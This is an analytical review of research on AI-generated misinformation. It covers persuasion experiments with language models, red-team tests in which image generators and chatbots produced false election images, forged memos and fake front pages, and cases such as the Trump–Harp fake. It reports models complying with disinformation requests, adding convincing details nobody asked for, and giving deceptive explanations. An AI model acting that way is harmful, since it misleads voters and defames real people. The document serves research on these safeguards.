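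These images illustrated a campaign and were not evidence for a false report, but the results show that a picture can provoke strong feelings without changing what people are willing to do.

The largest recent experiment on sharing, reported in Stefkovics and Gere's *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (2026), compared false news made by AI with false news made by people. The 27,000 participants came from 27 European countries. Each judged eight short items about the war in Ukraine, some with AI-generated images, without knowing who or what had made them. Participants rated false items by AI only about 0.05 points higher than false items by people on a four-point scale of perceived truth. The source also made almost no difference to their willingness to share. About 26% of responses to false items expressed some willingness to share them, compared with 34%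 for real ones.

Stefkovics and Gere suggest that their findings extend to false news with AI-generated images, but they didn't compare the same items with and without pictures. They also didn't observe real sharing, which depends partly on what a platform recommends. The study shows that AI-made false news can be about as believable as ordinary false news, but not that AI makes each item more persuasive.

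*Labeling AI-generated media online* used more realistic material. One experiment used 14 misleading AI images that had circulated online, and another used 29. But the study tested warning labels, and every post had an image, so it can't isolate the effect of adding an image.

### Arguments full of factual claims

The evidence that AI persuades people is stronger for text than for images, especially for conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models that was trying to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

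Instructing the models to use facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies tested. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the models received only a general instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to moral values and attempts to draw out personal experiences did worse than the general instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 otherwise. If the relationship were causal, 15 extra claims would add about 4.5 points.

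The extra claims were often less accurate. For the same version of GPT-4o, the share of claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use information. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the automatic ratings against those of professional fact-checkers, and the two agreed well.

The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large open-weight model to use fabricated information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by about 2.5 percentage points, but persuasion did not increase significantly. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that inaccurate claims were more persuasive. This suggests that people respond to the amount of apparent evidence and often don't notice when its quality falls. However, this was a weak test of fabrication because it changed only a small share of the claims.

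These numbers come from conversations that averaged nine minutes. A 200-word message, which is closer to a social media post, moved opinions by about 7 points. More than a third of the immediate effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained a month later. The participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would voluntarily have long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot.

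Newer models have also been more persuasive than skilled humans. The human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) included 4 world champions and 11 continental champions in competitive debating. Like most earlier tests of AI persuasion, the study used only text.

None of this directly measures belief in a false news report. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) does. In its experiment with 1,192 Americans, 589 judged news headlines and the rest judged trivia. Participants rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then revise their rating. Half the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only "true" or "false", and others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3.

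A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. When an explanation's conclusion didn't follow from its stated facts, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower than with a logically valid explanation. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking did not clearly protect people.

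The study by Danry and colleagues is the closest evidence that detailed reasoning makes false claims more believable. If faulty logic weakens a deceptive explanation, a model that avoids such mistakes should deceive more effectively. But the researchers chose the better explanations from many that GPT-3 had produced, so they didn't compare a weak model with a strong one. They also presented the text as an AI system's assessment of a headline, and people might give the same explanation less weight if they read it under a stranger's post.

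### Whether models can pick a persuasive picture

A deceiver would gain more from a reasoning model if the model could predict which picture would convince people. Current evidence suggests that models do this poorly. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* reports a test of four small models on AI-generated images paired with messages such as "Make coffee at home". Human raters largely agreed on whether each picture was persuasive. The models scored between 50.6% and 65.2% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

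Three of the four models scored lower, by up to 8.3 percentage points, when they were prompted to reason first. They tended to treat a picture as persuasive if it contained something related to the message, such as a coffee machine. After training on explanations that considered several aspects of a picture, all four scored between 72% and 76%.

Larger models have this problem too. Park and Kim (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness*, tested models including GPT-5 on 562 pairs of images and messages on which the raters agreed almost perfectly. The models called too many pictures persuasive. People preferred pictures that showed the message's main subject, but they didn't consider that enough to make a picture persuasive. When the researchers broke the models' explanations into steps, they found that the difficulty was in connecting the objects in a picture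 to its intended point.

The raters in both studies judged how well a picture supported a message, and nobody measured whether it changed a viewer's mind. The results also put only a modest limit on deception, because a deceiver can post several pictures and keep the one that gets the most attention. For text, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on records of how people's opinions had changed and used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the persuasiveness of two open-weight models by 2.3 points on average. A similar method might work for pictures if someone collected enough reactions to them.

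### Prior beliefs and corrections

People resist claims that conflict with what they already think, so prior beliefs are often a reason to expect small effects. The experimental evidence for this is mixed. In Newman and colleagues' study, photographs had little effect when students already knew the celebrity. In the 2023 experiment on MH370 and Ukraine, Hameleers and van der Meer found that people inclined towards conspiracy theories considered the false MH370 story more credible in every format. But opponents of immigration did not find the misleading von der Leyen posts more credible than other people did, contrary to what Weikmann and colleagues expected.

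Existing opinions did not prevent persuasion in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had initially disagreed. People who disagree have further to move, and the model could answer their objections over several turns, which a single false post can't do. Danry and colleagues found that a deceptive explanation had more effect on people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline.

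The skills that help a model argue for a false claim can also help it correct one. *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models* (Plebe, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 2,190 Americans talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they believed (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. In Hameleers and van der Meer's experiment, fact-checks reduced the credibility of false text, AI images and out-of-context video by similar amounts.

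Better arguments for false claims and for corrections would not necessarily cancel out, however, because a false picture can reach people who never asked for it, while a corrective conversation needs a willing participant.

### An experiment on images and reasoning together

No published experiment appears to have varied both a model's reasoning ability and the use of an image, then measured the effect on human belief. The idea that the two together are especially persuasive is therefore an inference from separate research on each. Studies of pictures find small and inconsistent gains from adding them, while studies of detailed text find larger effects. These effects might add up, or a good picture might make a good argument more convincing. They might also overlap, since a vivid description can have some of the same effect as a photograph.

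A direct test would randomly assign people to posts that differ in three ways: text alone or text with an image, a weaker or a stronger model, and a true or a false claim. Let $B$ be average belief in the false claims on a scale of 0 to 100. The extra effect of combining an image with a stronger model is

$$I = (B_{\text{image, strong}} - B_{\text{text, strong}}) - (B_{\text{image, weak}} - B_{\text{text, weak}})$$

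Suppose average belief is 30 for the weaker model's text alone and 33 when it adds an image. If the stronger model scores 35 with text alone and 38 with an image, adding an image raises belief by 3 points in both cases and $I$ is zero. If the stronger model scores 44 with an image instead, the increase is 9 points for the stronger model and 3 for the weaker one, so $I$ is 6.

Experiments need to include true claims as well as false ones because an image might make people believe both more readily. If belief in both rose equally, people would be no worse at telling them apart, but more people would believe the false claims.

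Detecting the combined effect $I$ requires a large sample. If $N$ people each judge one false claim and their answers have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error is about $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ for the average effect of adding an image and $4\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ for $I$, so detecting a combined effect of the same size takes four times as many people. With a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point combined effect at the usual 5% significance level would require about 8,700 people for the false claims alone. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger experiment than that.

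Two more groups would make the results easier to interpret. One would see the weaker model's picture with the stronger model's text, to show whether the stronger model's gain came from a better picture or a better argument. The other would see a real photograph with the same false text, for comparison with the generated image. Participants should report whether they think the image is real, whether they believe the claim, what they think of the people involved, and whether they would share the post or act on it. Half of them should have time to search online before answering, in case the stronger model's advantage appears only when people check.

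## What models produced when testers asked for false images

Anyone who wants to deceive people with an AI-generated image first has to get a model to make it. Companies train their models to refuse some requests, and many also filter what users type and what the system produces. In a red-team test, testers ask for harmful output and record whether the model supplies it. Most of the published tests on false images come from advocacy groups, journalists and one company that rates news sources, and they focus on politics.

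### Tests from 2024 and 2025

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, wrote 40 requests about the 2024 US presidential election and tried each one on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. CCDH counted a trial as a failure if the image amounted to election disinformation, which included pictures that could support a false claim about a candidate or fraud. CCDH's *Fake Image Factories* reports that 41% of the 160 trials failed. Companies have since replaced the models behind these products, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

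The average pass rate of 59% understates how available false images were, because a deceiver needs only one tool to comply. If each of the four tools had passed 59% of the time, independently of the others, all four would have passed on the same request only about 12% of the time ($0.59^4 \approx 0.12$). The true share was probably higher, because a request that sets off one company's filter is likely to set off another's, but it can't have been more than 59%.

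NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests new generators using its database of false claims. In October 2025, it asked Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, for footage supporting 20 false claims and got it for 16. Two months later, it tested Nano Banana Pro, a Google image generator that can look up information before generating an image. In *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) report that the model made a convincing image for all 30 false claims tested, each on the first attempt.

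The 30 claims had all spread online in October or November 2025. NewsGuard picked five for each of six subjects: health, US politics, European politics, the Middle East, Russian influence operations and major brands. Its analysts turned each claim into a short request in a standard form and counted a trial as a failure if the model produced an image that advanced the claim. Nine of the requests involved public figures, and the model depicted them every time. In August 2024, by contrast, NewsGuard found that Midjourney blocked every request for an image of Joe Biden or Donald Trump.

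For three claims, Nano Banana Pro added credible details that the testers hadn't requested. It put a real news anchor into a fabricated television bulletin. It also made a fake social media post by the chief executive of Cracker Barrel, a US restaurant chain, with an invented account handle based on the executive's real name. The testers hadn't supplied that name and didn't need to know it. Chomnalez and Rubinson suggest that the model searched for the name, although it could also have learned it in training.

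Cracker Barrel told NewsGuard that the executive had never made the statement. Google asked to see the images, and NewsGuard sent samples but received no comment.

A model that fulfilled all 30 requests could still refuse some similar ones. If it refused a share $r$ of them, the chance of seeing no refusals in 30 requests would be $(1-r)^{30}$, which stays above 5% until $r$ reaches about 9.5%. For Sora 2's 16 out of 20, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. Both calculations treat the claims as a random sample, but for the Nano Banana Pro test, NewsGuard chose only claims that a picture could plausibly support, so the result is weak evidence about false claims in general.

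### Candidates and front pages in late 2026

NewsGuard tested an OpenAI product again shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* reports that OpenAI's new image generator produced images conveying false claims about midterm candidates 80% of the time.

In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* reported that ChatGPT's new image generator readily made fake front pages for real newspapers, with false stories about European leaders. These fakes rely on two strengths of recent generators described earlier, legible lettering and convincing imitation of trusted formats.

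NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings. It publishes free reports such as the *2026 Elections Misinformation Tracker*, but it also sells NewsGuard for AI, FAILSafe for AI, and access to the database that supplied the claims for the Nano Banana Pro test. Alarming results help advertise all three. NewsGuard published many of the Nano Banana Pro images, so readers can judge those directly, but its commercial interest could have influenced decisions that are harder to check, such as which claims to test and when. Similar results from a group with nothing to sell would be stronger evidence.

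### How chatbots answered election conspiracy theories

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University's law school, carried out the broadest of these studies between February and August 2026. The center is not a vendor, but it presses companies and lawmakers for stronger safeguards. Its researchers put false claims about US elections to six chatbots, then asked AI tools to make false evidence for the same kinds of claim. Two of the study's seven authors have described it at length, Abdiaziz Ahmed in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) and Lawrence Norden in an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026).

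For the first part, the researchers took claims from the profiles and social media feeds of people who deny election results, including claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens. They posed as users who sympathised with these theories and kept pressing after the first answer. A chatbot failed if it endorsed a theory, and none of the six did.

Norden had expected worse, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. The chatbots did flatter the supposed conspiracy theorists, often by praising their patriotism, but then presented evidence against the theory. Norden thinks this works better than telling people they are foolish.

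The details were less reliable. Half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error. For example, when asked whether one bribed election worker could rig a result, Claude correctly explained why this was implausible, but added that ballots are counted only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the broken links were not entirely the chatbots' fault, because they led to US government pages that the current administration had taken down.

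Other tests suggest that chatbots handle familiar theories better than new claims. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites NewsGuard's finding that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers about the news in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that in October 2026, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated accusations from a new fake video about a Senate candidate. In response to this worry, Norden argues that election conspiracy theories change very little between elections, so a chatbot that can rebut old ones is partly prepared for new ones.

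NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false narratives more often than the AI summaries that appear above search results. Google's summaries debunked them most of the time, but Microsoft Bing's mostly failed to. Microsoft replied that its answers were grounded in search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. The failed queries NPR had shared with Microsoft then stopped producing AI summaries.

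### How image tools handled the same theories

All six image generators in the Brennan Center's spring test produced false election material. The results included images of a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, an invented raid on a voter registration drive, and a memo on federal letterhead reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some tools also made false audio or video.

As in NewsGuard's test, the tools sometimes made a fake more persuasive than the testers had asked for. Norden says they added government seals and real officials without being asked, and that the lettering was very convincing, whereas a couple of years earlier it might have given a fake away.

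According to Norden, every tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items. That finding shows that none had a reliable safeguard, but it is too vague for comparing companies. It is also unclear how a count should treat partial refusals. When asked for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, the generator Runway drew the scene with ordinary letters instead of ballots. This left out the one detail that suggested fraud but supplied most of the requested image. Ahmed argues that substitutions like this are a weak barrier and that an outright refusal may sometimes be better.

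The researchers also asked chatbots to help plan the false content, and all of them gave advice on making it convincing. Most refused to draft a hundred ready-made requests for image tools, explaining that this would help spread disinformation. Grok, the chatbot built into X, drafted the whole set. It warned that some of the material could lead to civil unrest, but noted that election disinformation wasn't on its list of disallowed activities. In a more recent run, it complied without mentioning the list. Norden and Harris (2026) conclude in *The Second AI Election* that the election safeguards on six popular models are easy to bypass.

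### Why the safeguards differed

The Brennan Center's results only partly support the conclusion that companies protect text much better than images, because the two halves of the study tested different things. Chatbots had to say in their own voice whether a claim was true, while image tools were asked to make something. For a fair comparison, testers would have had to ask the chatbots to write a false news report or a forged memo.

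Chatbots might do worse on that test than they did on the conspiracy theories. All of them would advise on convincing false content, and an open-weight model had already written false news stories on request for Zhang and colleagues' dataset of manipulated news. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difference between answering a question and carrying out an instruction, regardless of the medium.

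Image requests can be harder to judge than written claims. A chatbot can check the claim that voting machines were rigged against extensive reporting and court records. But whether a picture of someone at a drop box misleads depends on how somebody later presents it, so the company has to guess the purpose from the wording of the request. It is more surprising that tools also made forged government memos, which are easier to judge because the false claim is written in the memo itself.

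Chatbots also can't reliably identify these images afterwards. Most chatbots in the study failed to recognise AI-generated images, including their own. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports much the same after a California transparency law took effect in August.

### The October rerun

The Brennan Center repeated its image requests in October 2026, two to three weeks before the midterms. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) found that, of the companies behind the six generators, only OpenAI had made real safety improvements. The table combines the changes that Ahmed describes with those in EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

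| Generator | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Consistently drew cartoons in response to requests about election fraud |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | Made more realistic images with no visible watermark, though an invisible one remained |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |
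| The other three | Made false election material | Little change |

The phrase "more willing than ever" in the rerun's title overstates these changes. Gemini's fakes became more convincing, which makes it less safe, but the table doesn't show it accepting any request it used to refuse. Only Meta AI clearly did so, and that could be due to chance, because these systems can respond differently to the same request on different days. Suppose an unchanged Meta AI refuses a request with probability $r$ each time. It would then refuse in April and comply in October with probability $r(1-r)$, which can be as high as 25%. Testing each request several times in each round would show whether Meta AI had become more willing.

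A journalist's trial a few days later shows how much results can vary. In *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, Pearl (2026) describes asking Gemini and ChatGPT for a realistic picture of ballot fraud. Gemini, which had just done badly in the rerun, refused. ChatGPT drew a cartoon, as OpenAI had promised, but produced a photorealistic version later in the same conversation. This was Pearl's first attempt at an election deepfake, and although the image looked a little staged, Pearl found it plausible enough to add a watermark before publishing it. A reporter from the technology site CNET, who asked ChatGPT for a different polling-place scene, could only get a cartoon.

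OpenAI's head of elections, Josh Lawson, told CNET that the company wants to "degrade the evidentiary value of an image" while leaving users free to make social commentary. This is sensible because a cartoon of ballot fraud can still be unfair to election workers, but nobody will mistake it for a photograph of a crime. Lawson described the measure as one more layer of friction, which fairly describes how it performed for the two journalists. OpenAI had not answered Gizmodo's questions when Pearl's article appeared.

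In the same month, OpenAI was the only company to improve in the Brennan Center's test, but its generator failed 80% of the time in NewsGuard's. Both results can be true because the testers requested different images. The Brennan Center's requests were largely about election interference and discouraging voting, which OpenAI's cartoon rule covers. NewsGuard asked for false images of candidates, and a picture of a politician in an invented scandal may well fall outside the rule.

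Norden said in August that none of the companies had consulted the Brennan Center before the study, but that the center's staff contacted all the major AI companies on the day of publication and those that had replied were willing to talk.

### Whether reasoning made a difference

These tests weren't designed to isolate the effect of reasoning. NewsGuard didn't run its 30 claims through Nano Banana Pro with web search switched off, or through the older Nano Banana. The difference between Sora 2's 80% and Nano Banana Pro's 100% can't be attributed to reasoning either, because the two tests used different claims, and Sora 2 makes video while Nano Banana Pro makes still images. OpenAI also restricted depictions of living public figures in Sora, and Google had announced no such restriction for its generator.

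The closest thing to a comparison is the Brennan Center study's observation of two ChatGPT modes, a fast one and a slower one that works through a request before responding. In the first round, the slower mode declined to make a fake Department of Homeland Security memo, offered a copy marked as fictional instead, and would not remove the mark. The fast mode would supply the memo unmarked. By October, the slower mode refused the request altogether and the fast mode drew a cartoon.

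The mode that reasoned more was stricter both times. A model that spends longer on a request may be more likely to notice what the result is for. But this evidence comes from a single memo, and the two modes may also differ in their training and filters. A stricter slow mode also does little to limit the availability of false images if everyone can use the fast one, and companies often reserve slower modes for paying customers.

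A direct test would put the same requests to one system twice, with reasoning on and off. Requests that succeed both times or fail both times reveal nothing about the difference. If $b$ requests succeed only with reasoning and $c$ succeed only without it, the usual test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

Suppose that, out of 100 requests, 5 succeed only with reasoning and 15 only without it. Then $z$ is about −2.2, just enough evidence, by the usual standard, that reasoning makes the system more likely to refuse. People who didn't know which mode produced each image could then compare the images from requests that succeeded in both modes. This comparison matters more for the capability premise, because a system could refuse more often with reasoning on and still make better fakes when it complied.

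### What a compliance rate can establish

The small samples matter less for the availability premise than they would for a ranking of companies, because the premise requires only one tool that makes false images. Six well-known tools made false election images in the spring of 2026. The tests also mostly covered commercial services, so even a high refusal rate would not have accounted for open-weight generators.

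These rates go out of date quickly. NewsGuard tested Nano Banana Pro within two weeks of its release, and Google has since announced another generator. ChatGPT's response to election requests changed between spring and October. Companies can also adjust a filter without announcing it.

These tests also count only one kind of mistake, which is producing a false image on request. A generator that refused every request would get a perfect score, although it would be useless to a satirist or a teacher. Pearl points out that Gemini would have refused in the same way whether the request was for satire or fraud. To judge a safeguard, testers would need to include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones and report how often the tool refused them too.

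A model's compliance with a request also doesn't show that people would believe the image. The testers mostly judged for themselves whether an image was convincing, and they knew it was fake. EconoTimes notes that the Brennan Center's work measured how generators responded to test requests, not how many voters saw such material or changed their minds because of it. Experiments on viewers found small and inconsistent effects, so a 100% compliance rate could still lead to very little persuasion.

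None of the studies compared the generators with ordinary editing software, which might be the better tool for some of the fakes. Anyone can change the words in a screenshot of a social media post within minutes, and a forged memo needs little more than a word processor and a copied letterhead. Forgeries of this kind were about as common as AI-generated images in Borenstein and colleagues' collection of posts. A compliant generator probably saves a deceiver the most work on the drop-box scene and the raid on the registration drive, because an editor would have to find suitable photographs and combine them without visible joins.

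## Documented cases and the harm they did

Red-team tests show whether a model can produce misleading images, but not whether people use such images to mislead or whether anyone is harmed as a result. The reports on the five cases below don't establish that any of the images came from a model that reasons before generating an image.

### An explosion at the Pentagon

In May 2023, a synthetic picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread across social media as breaking news. There had been no explosion. Wu and colleagues report that share prices dipped briefly at about the same time, before official denials took hold. Their review doesn't name the image generator, and the case predates the commercial image tools that reason or search the web.

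The dip is the closest thing to a measured harm in any of the five cases, because exchanges record every price. But prices move for many reasons, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the picture caused the dip. Despite the quick recovery, anyone who sold at the bottom because of the picture and bought back after the recovery lost money, and whoever took the other side of the trade gained.

### The killings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti

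In early 2026, federal immigration agents shot and killed Renee Nicole Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* describes the false images that appeared within hours. Posts about Good included photographs of other people under her name, fake screenshots of a criminal record, and a video clip that falsely showed her driving into the agent who shot her. An AI-generated video and still showed Pretti on his knees while an agent pointed a pistol at his head. Mainstream news media and at least one US lawmaker circulated the still.

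The fakes about Good made her look like a criminal, while the picture of Pretti had the opposite slant and made his killing look like an execution. An agent really had shot Pretti dead, so the picture showed a false scene of a real event, as a generated photograph of a real flood would.

According to Biometric Update, many of these images were not especially advanced, and they worked because they appeared before official details did. The article says they had shaped opinion by the time corrections emerged, but it includes no survey or other measurement of this. Part of its argument relies on the head of Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection. The article doesn't name any image generator, and mislabelling a photograph doesn't require one.

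### Attacks on Riyadh airport

After attacks on Riyadh airport, AI-generated footage and an old video of Dubai airport circulated online as if they showed the event. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, exposed both. Its summary doesn't name the tool behind the AI footage or report any consequences.

Both fakes supported the same claim, but the Dubai video needed no AI generator, only a recording of another airport in the same region. Synthetic pictures of airports under attack are not new. Wu and colleagues mention a 2024 Reuters fact-check of AI-generated photographs that supposedly showed airliners landing at a burning Beirut airport.

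### Donald Trump and Natalie Harp

The best-documented case of 2026 is an AI-generated picture of President Trump kissing a White House aide, Natalie Harp, on a golf course. Nover and Waldvogel (2026) traced it for The Washington Post in *Images of Trump kissing Natalie Harp went viral. They're AI-generated fakes*. Two versions, one clear and one blurry, surfaced on 14 September. That evening, X user Mykhailo Rohoza posted the clear one with a sarcastic comment about family values, and the post drew more than 10 million views. Rohoza told the reporters it was a joke. Keith Edwards, a left-wing influencer, used the picture as the thumbnail of a YouTube video that didn't discuss it. Edwards said his team had found it online and hadn't verified its source.

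People spotted the fake quickly. The woman's hand had six fingers, and a commenter posted a close-up of it under one popular copy. A full account didn't appear until Thursday, when the BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh published a nine-part thread. OpenAI's detector flagged the clear version. Neither OpenAI's detector nor Google's flagged the blurry version at first, but Sardarizadeh later found a copy that Google's did flag.

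Those results show that AI tools from two companies had processed copies of the picture, but not which tool made the first one. Rohoza said he had found a blurry copy on X and used ChatGPT to brighten and sharpen it. If so, the clear version would have carried OpenAI's mark no matter where the picture came from. Hany Farid, an expert on AI-generated images at Dartmouth College, thought it more likely that the clear version came first and someone blurred it to remove a watermark. Sardarizadeh couldn't tell which version came first or find the first person to post the picture.

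The White House called the picture fake and blamed Democrats. Some viewers believed the picture, but nobody counted them, and many of the 10 million views could have come from people who were laughing at it. The documented effects are therefore an official denial, several days of work for fact-checkers, and whatever harm the episode did to Harp, who could suffer from the picture even if nobody believed it.

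In a few cases the maker of the tool is known. *Image Showing President Trump Using Walker Is NOT Real* (Duke, 2025) reports that a picture posted on X in December 2025 carried Google's watermark, which indicated that Google's AI had created it. Such a watermark shows which company made the tool, but not whether the model planned the picture or looked anything up first.

### James Talarico and the 2026 midterms

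James Talarico, a Democrat, won the Texas race for the US Senate in November 2026. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) describes him as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election. The case involves a series of fakes about him, so it has no single moment of exposure.

Paid promotion spread much of the AI material in this election. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the total was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, which was therefore at most about $62,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party were responsible for 90% of the ads. The party then lost heavily, and according to Javaid, Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

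Talarico's victory is weak evidence that the fakes did nothing, since he might have won by more without them. The party totals are also weak evidence, because a party that expects to lose may spend more, though they do make a very large effect unlikely. An AI-generated ad can be an obvious cartoon or carry a clear label, so the $187 million measures the use of AI in campaigns, and only some unknown part of it paid for misinformation.

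Other assessments after the vote reached similar conclusions. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reports that experts think the real harm may be deeper divisions and lost trust. *After the Vote*, by Open Measures, a group that monitors harmful content online, found that the results raised tensions within political communities but did not lead to disruptive activity.

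### A British study of 112 fakes

Single cases can't show how often false AI content is dangerous. The most systematic attempt to assess this is Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster. It covers 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that people in the UK saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The items include videos, audio, manipulated images and false chatbot statements, so the results are not specific to images.

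The researchers first asked whether each item gave people a substantively false or misleading understanding, and concluded that 94 did and the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. They then used a harm model, developed in a four-year research project, to estimate whether an item could cause or contribute to a specific consequence. The model covers eight fields, including social unrest and vigilante violence, abuse, online scams, damage to health, and changes in political attitudes.

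| Potential for specific consequences | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 46 | 41.1% |
| None or very limited | 66 | 58.9% |

Most of the items were probably not harmful in any specific way, even though most were seriously misleading. The other 46 had 58 possible outcomes between them. Of these, 39 would affect all or a large part of society, for example through social attitudes or climate policy. Ten would affect a particular community, eight would affect individuals outside any particular group, and one would affect a specific person.

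Full Fact describes the items as a snapshot of examples that show some of the potential effects, so they are not a random sample. A collection chosen to illustrate effects probably has a higher share of dangerous items than an average day on social media, and widely seen items are easier to find than obscure ones. The 41.1% therefore applies only to these 112 items and does not estimate the share of all AI misinformation that does harm. The report's opening claim that more people in the UK see AI misinformation than ever before may be true, but a single collection of examples can't establish a trend.

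Potential harm also differs from harm that happened. To measure the harm from an item, researchers would need to estimate

$$\Delta = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{people saw it}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{they did not see it})$$

Here $\Delta$ is the part of the harm that the item caused. Suppose an item falsely accuses a local man of a crime and a crowd gathers at his house. If the crowd had already been forming because of a rumour, the two probabilities might be close and $\Delta$ would be small. The harm model assesses whether such a connection is plausible but doesn't estimate either probability. Attributing harm to a single item is hardest for the 39 society-wide outcomes, because people's attitudes have many causes and almost everyone has seen other false claims too.

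### How common AI fakes are

In October 2026, Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) put AI-generated false content at nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks.

This figure describes a fact-checker's workload. A fact-checker chooses what to examine, and may favour AI fakes because readers ask about them or because a watermark makes the verdict easy. It may also miss many of them. Let $\pi$ be the AI share of all the claims that Full Fact could have chosen, and let $k$ be how many times likelier it is to choose an AI item than any other. The AI share $q$ of its published checks then satisfies

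$$\frac{q}{1-q} = k\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If $q$ is 24% and Full Fact is five times as likely to pick an AI item as a non-AI item, the true share is only about 6%. If it is a third as likely to pick an AI item, because good fakes escape notice, the true share is about 49%. Nobody knows $k$. The share of claims would also differ from the share of what people see, since one popular fake can reach more people than many ignored ones.

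Older counts were much lower. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year*, written for the 2024 elections, searched more than 300,000 Community Notes from the previous year and found AI-related terms in just over 1% of them. The same terms appeared in 6% of about 1,300 claims that PolitiFact, a US fact-checker, had rated false since the launch of ChatGPT. Part of the rise from 6% to nearly a quarter is probably real, because the tools have become much better and cheaper. But the two figures come from different organisations in different countries, and Brookings thought its own counts were too low.

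EconoTimes reports that NewsGuard found 32 false claims about the 2026 midterms in 432 places across 12 platforms by 26 October, an average of 13.5 places per claim. This count doesn't measure how many people saw each claim, and NewsGuard doesn't state in its tracker that every claim was AI-generated.

### Why better fakes may change little

Sceptics can accept all of these cases and still argue that a shortage of convincing fakes never limited misinformation, so a tool that makes more of them doesn't remove a real constraint.

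Demand is one limit on how far a false picture spreads, because people share pictures that suit what they already suspect or find funny. In *Trump in trouble*, Rozsa quotes the MS NOW columnist Kaivan Shroff, who thought the golf-course picture spread because of weeks of reporting on Harp's closeness to Trump. An equally realistic picture of Trump with an unknown official would probably have spread little. People also have limited time to look at posts, so a new fake may mostly take attention from an older one.

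Harm also depends on distribution. Someone with an audience has to share the generated picture, or someone has to pay to promote it, as the campaigns did in 2026. A person who can reach millions could usually have misled them with older material.

Older images and footage are also good enough to mislead people. According to Brookings, AI-generated content appeared only sporadically, even when people badly wanted information and little was available, and recycled or misleadingly captioned pictures circulated instead. The Riyadh fake that used footage of Dubai and the mislabelled photographs of Good fit this pattern. Experiments on belief also support the point, since AI-generated images have not reliably convinced people more than text or real footage with a false caption.

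During the 2024 British general election, a journalist told Press Gazette that newsrooms had not seen the massive rise in AI-generated fakes they had feared. Commentators had expected AI to flood voters with disinformation in that year's elections. DIGIT, reporting on research into those elections, mentions an earlier study by the same institute that found limited evidence that AI had affected candidates' results. By the 2026 midterms, the tools were far better and campaigns spent thousands of times as much on promoting AI ads, but observers still found no sign that the ads had swayed the elections.

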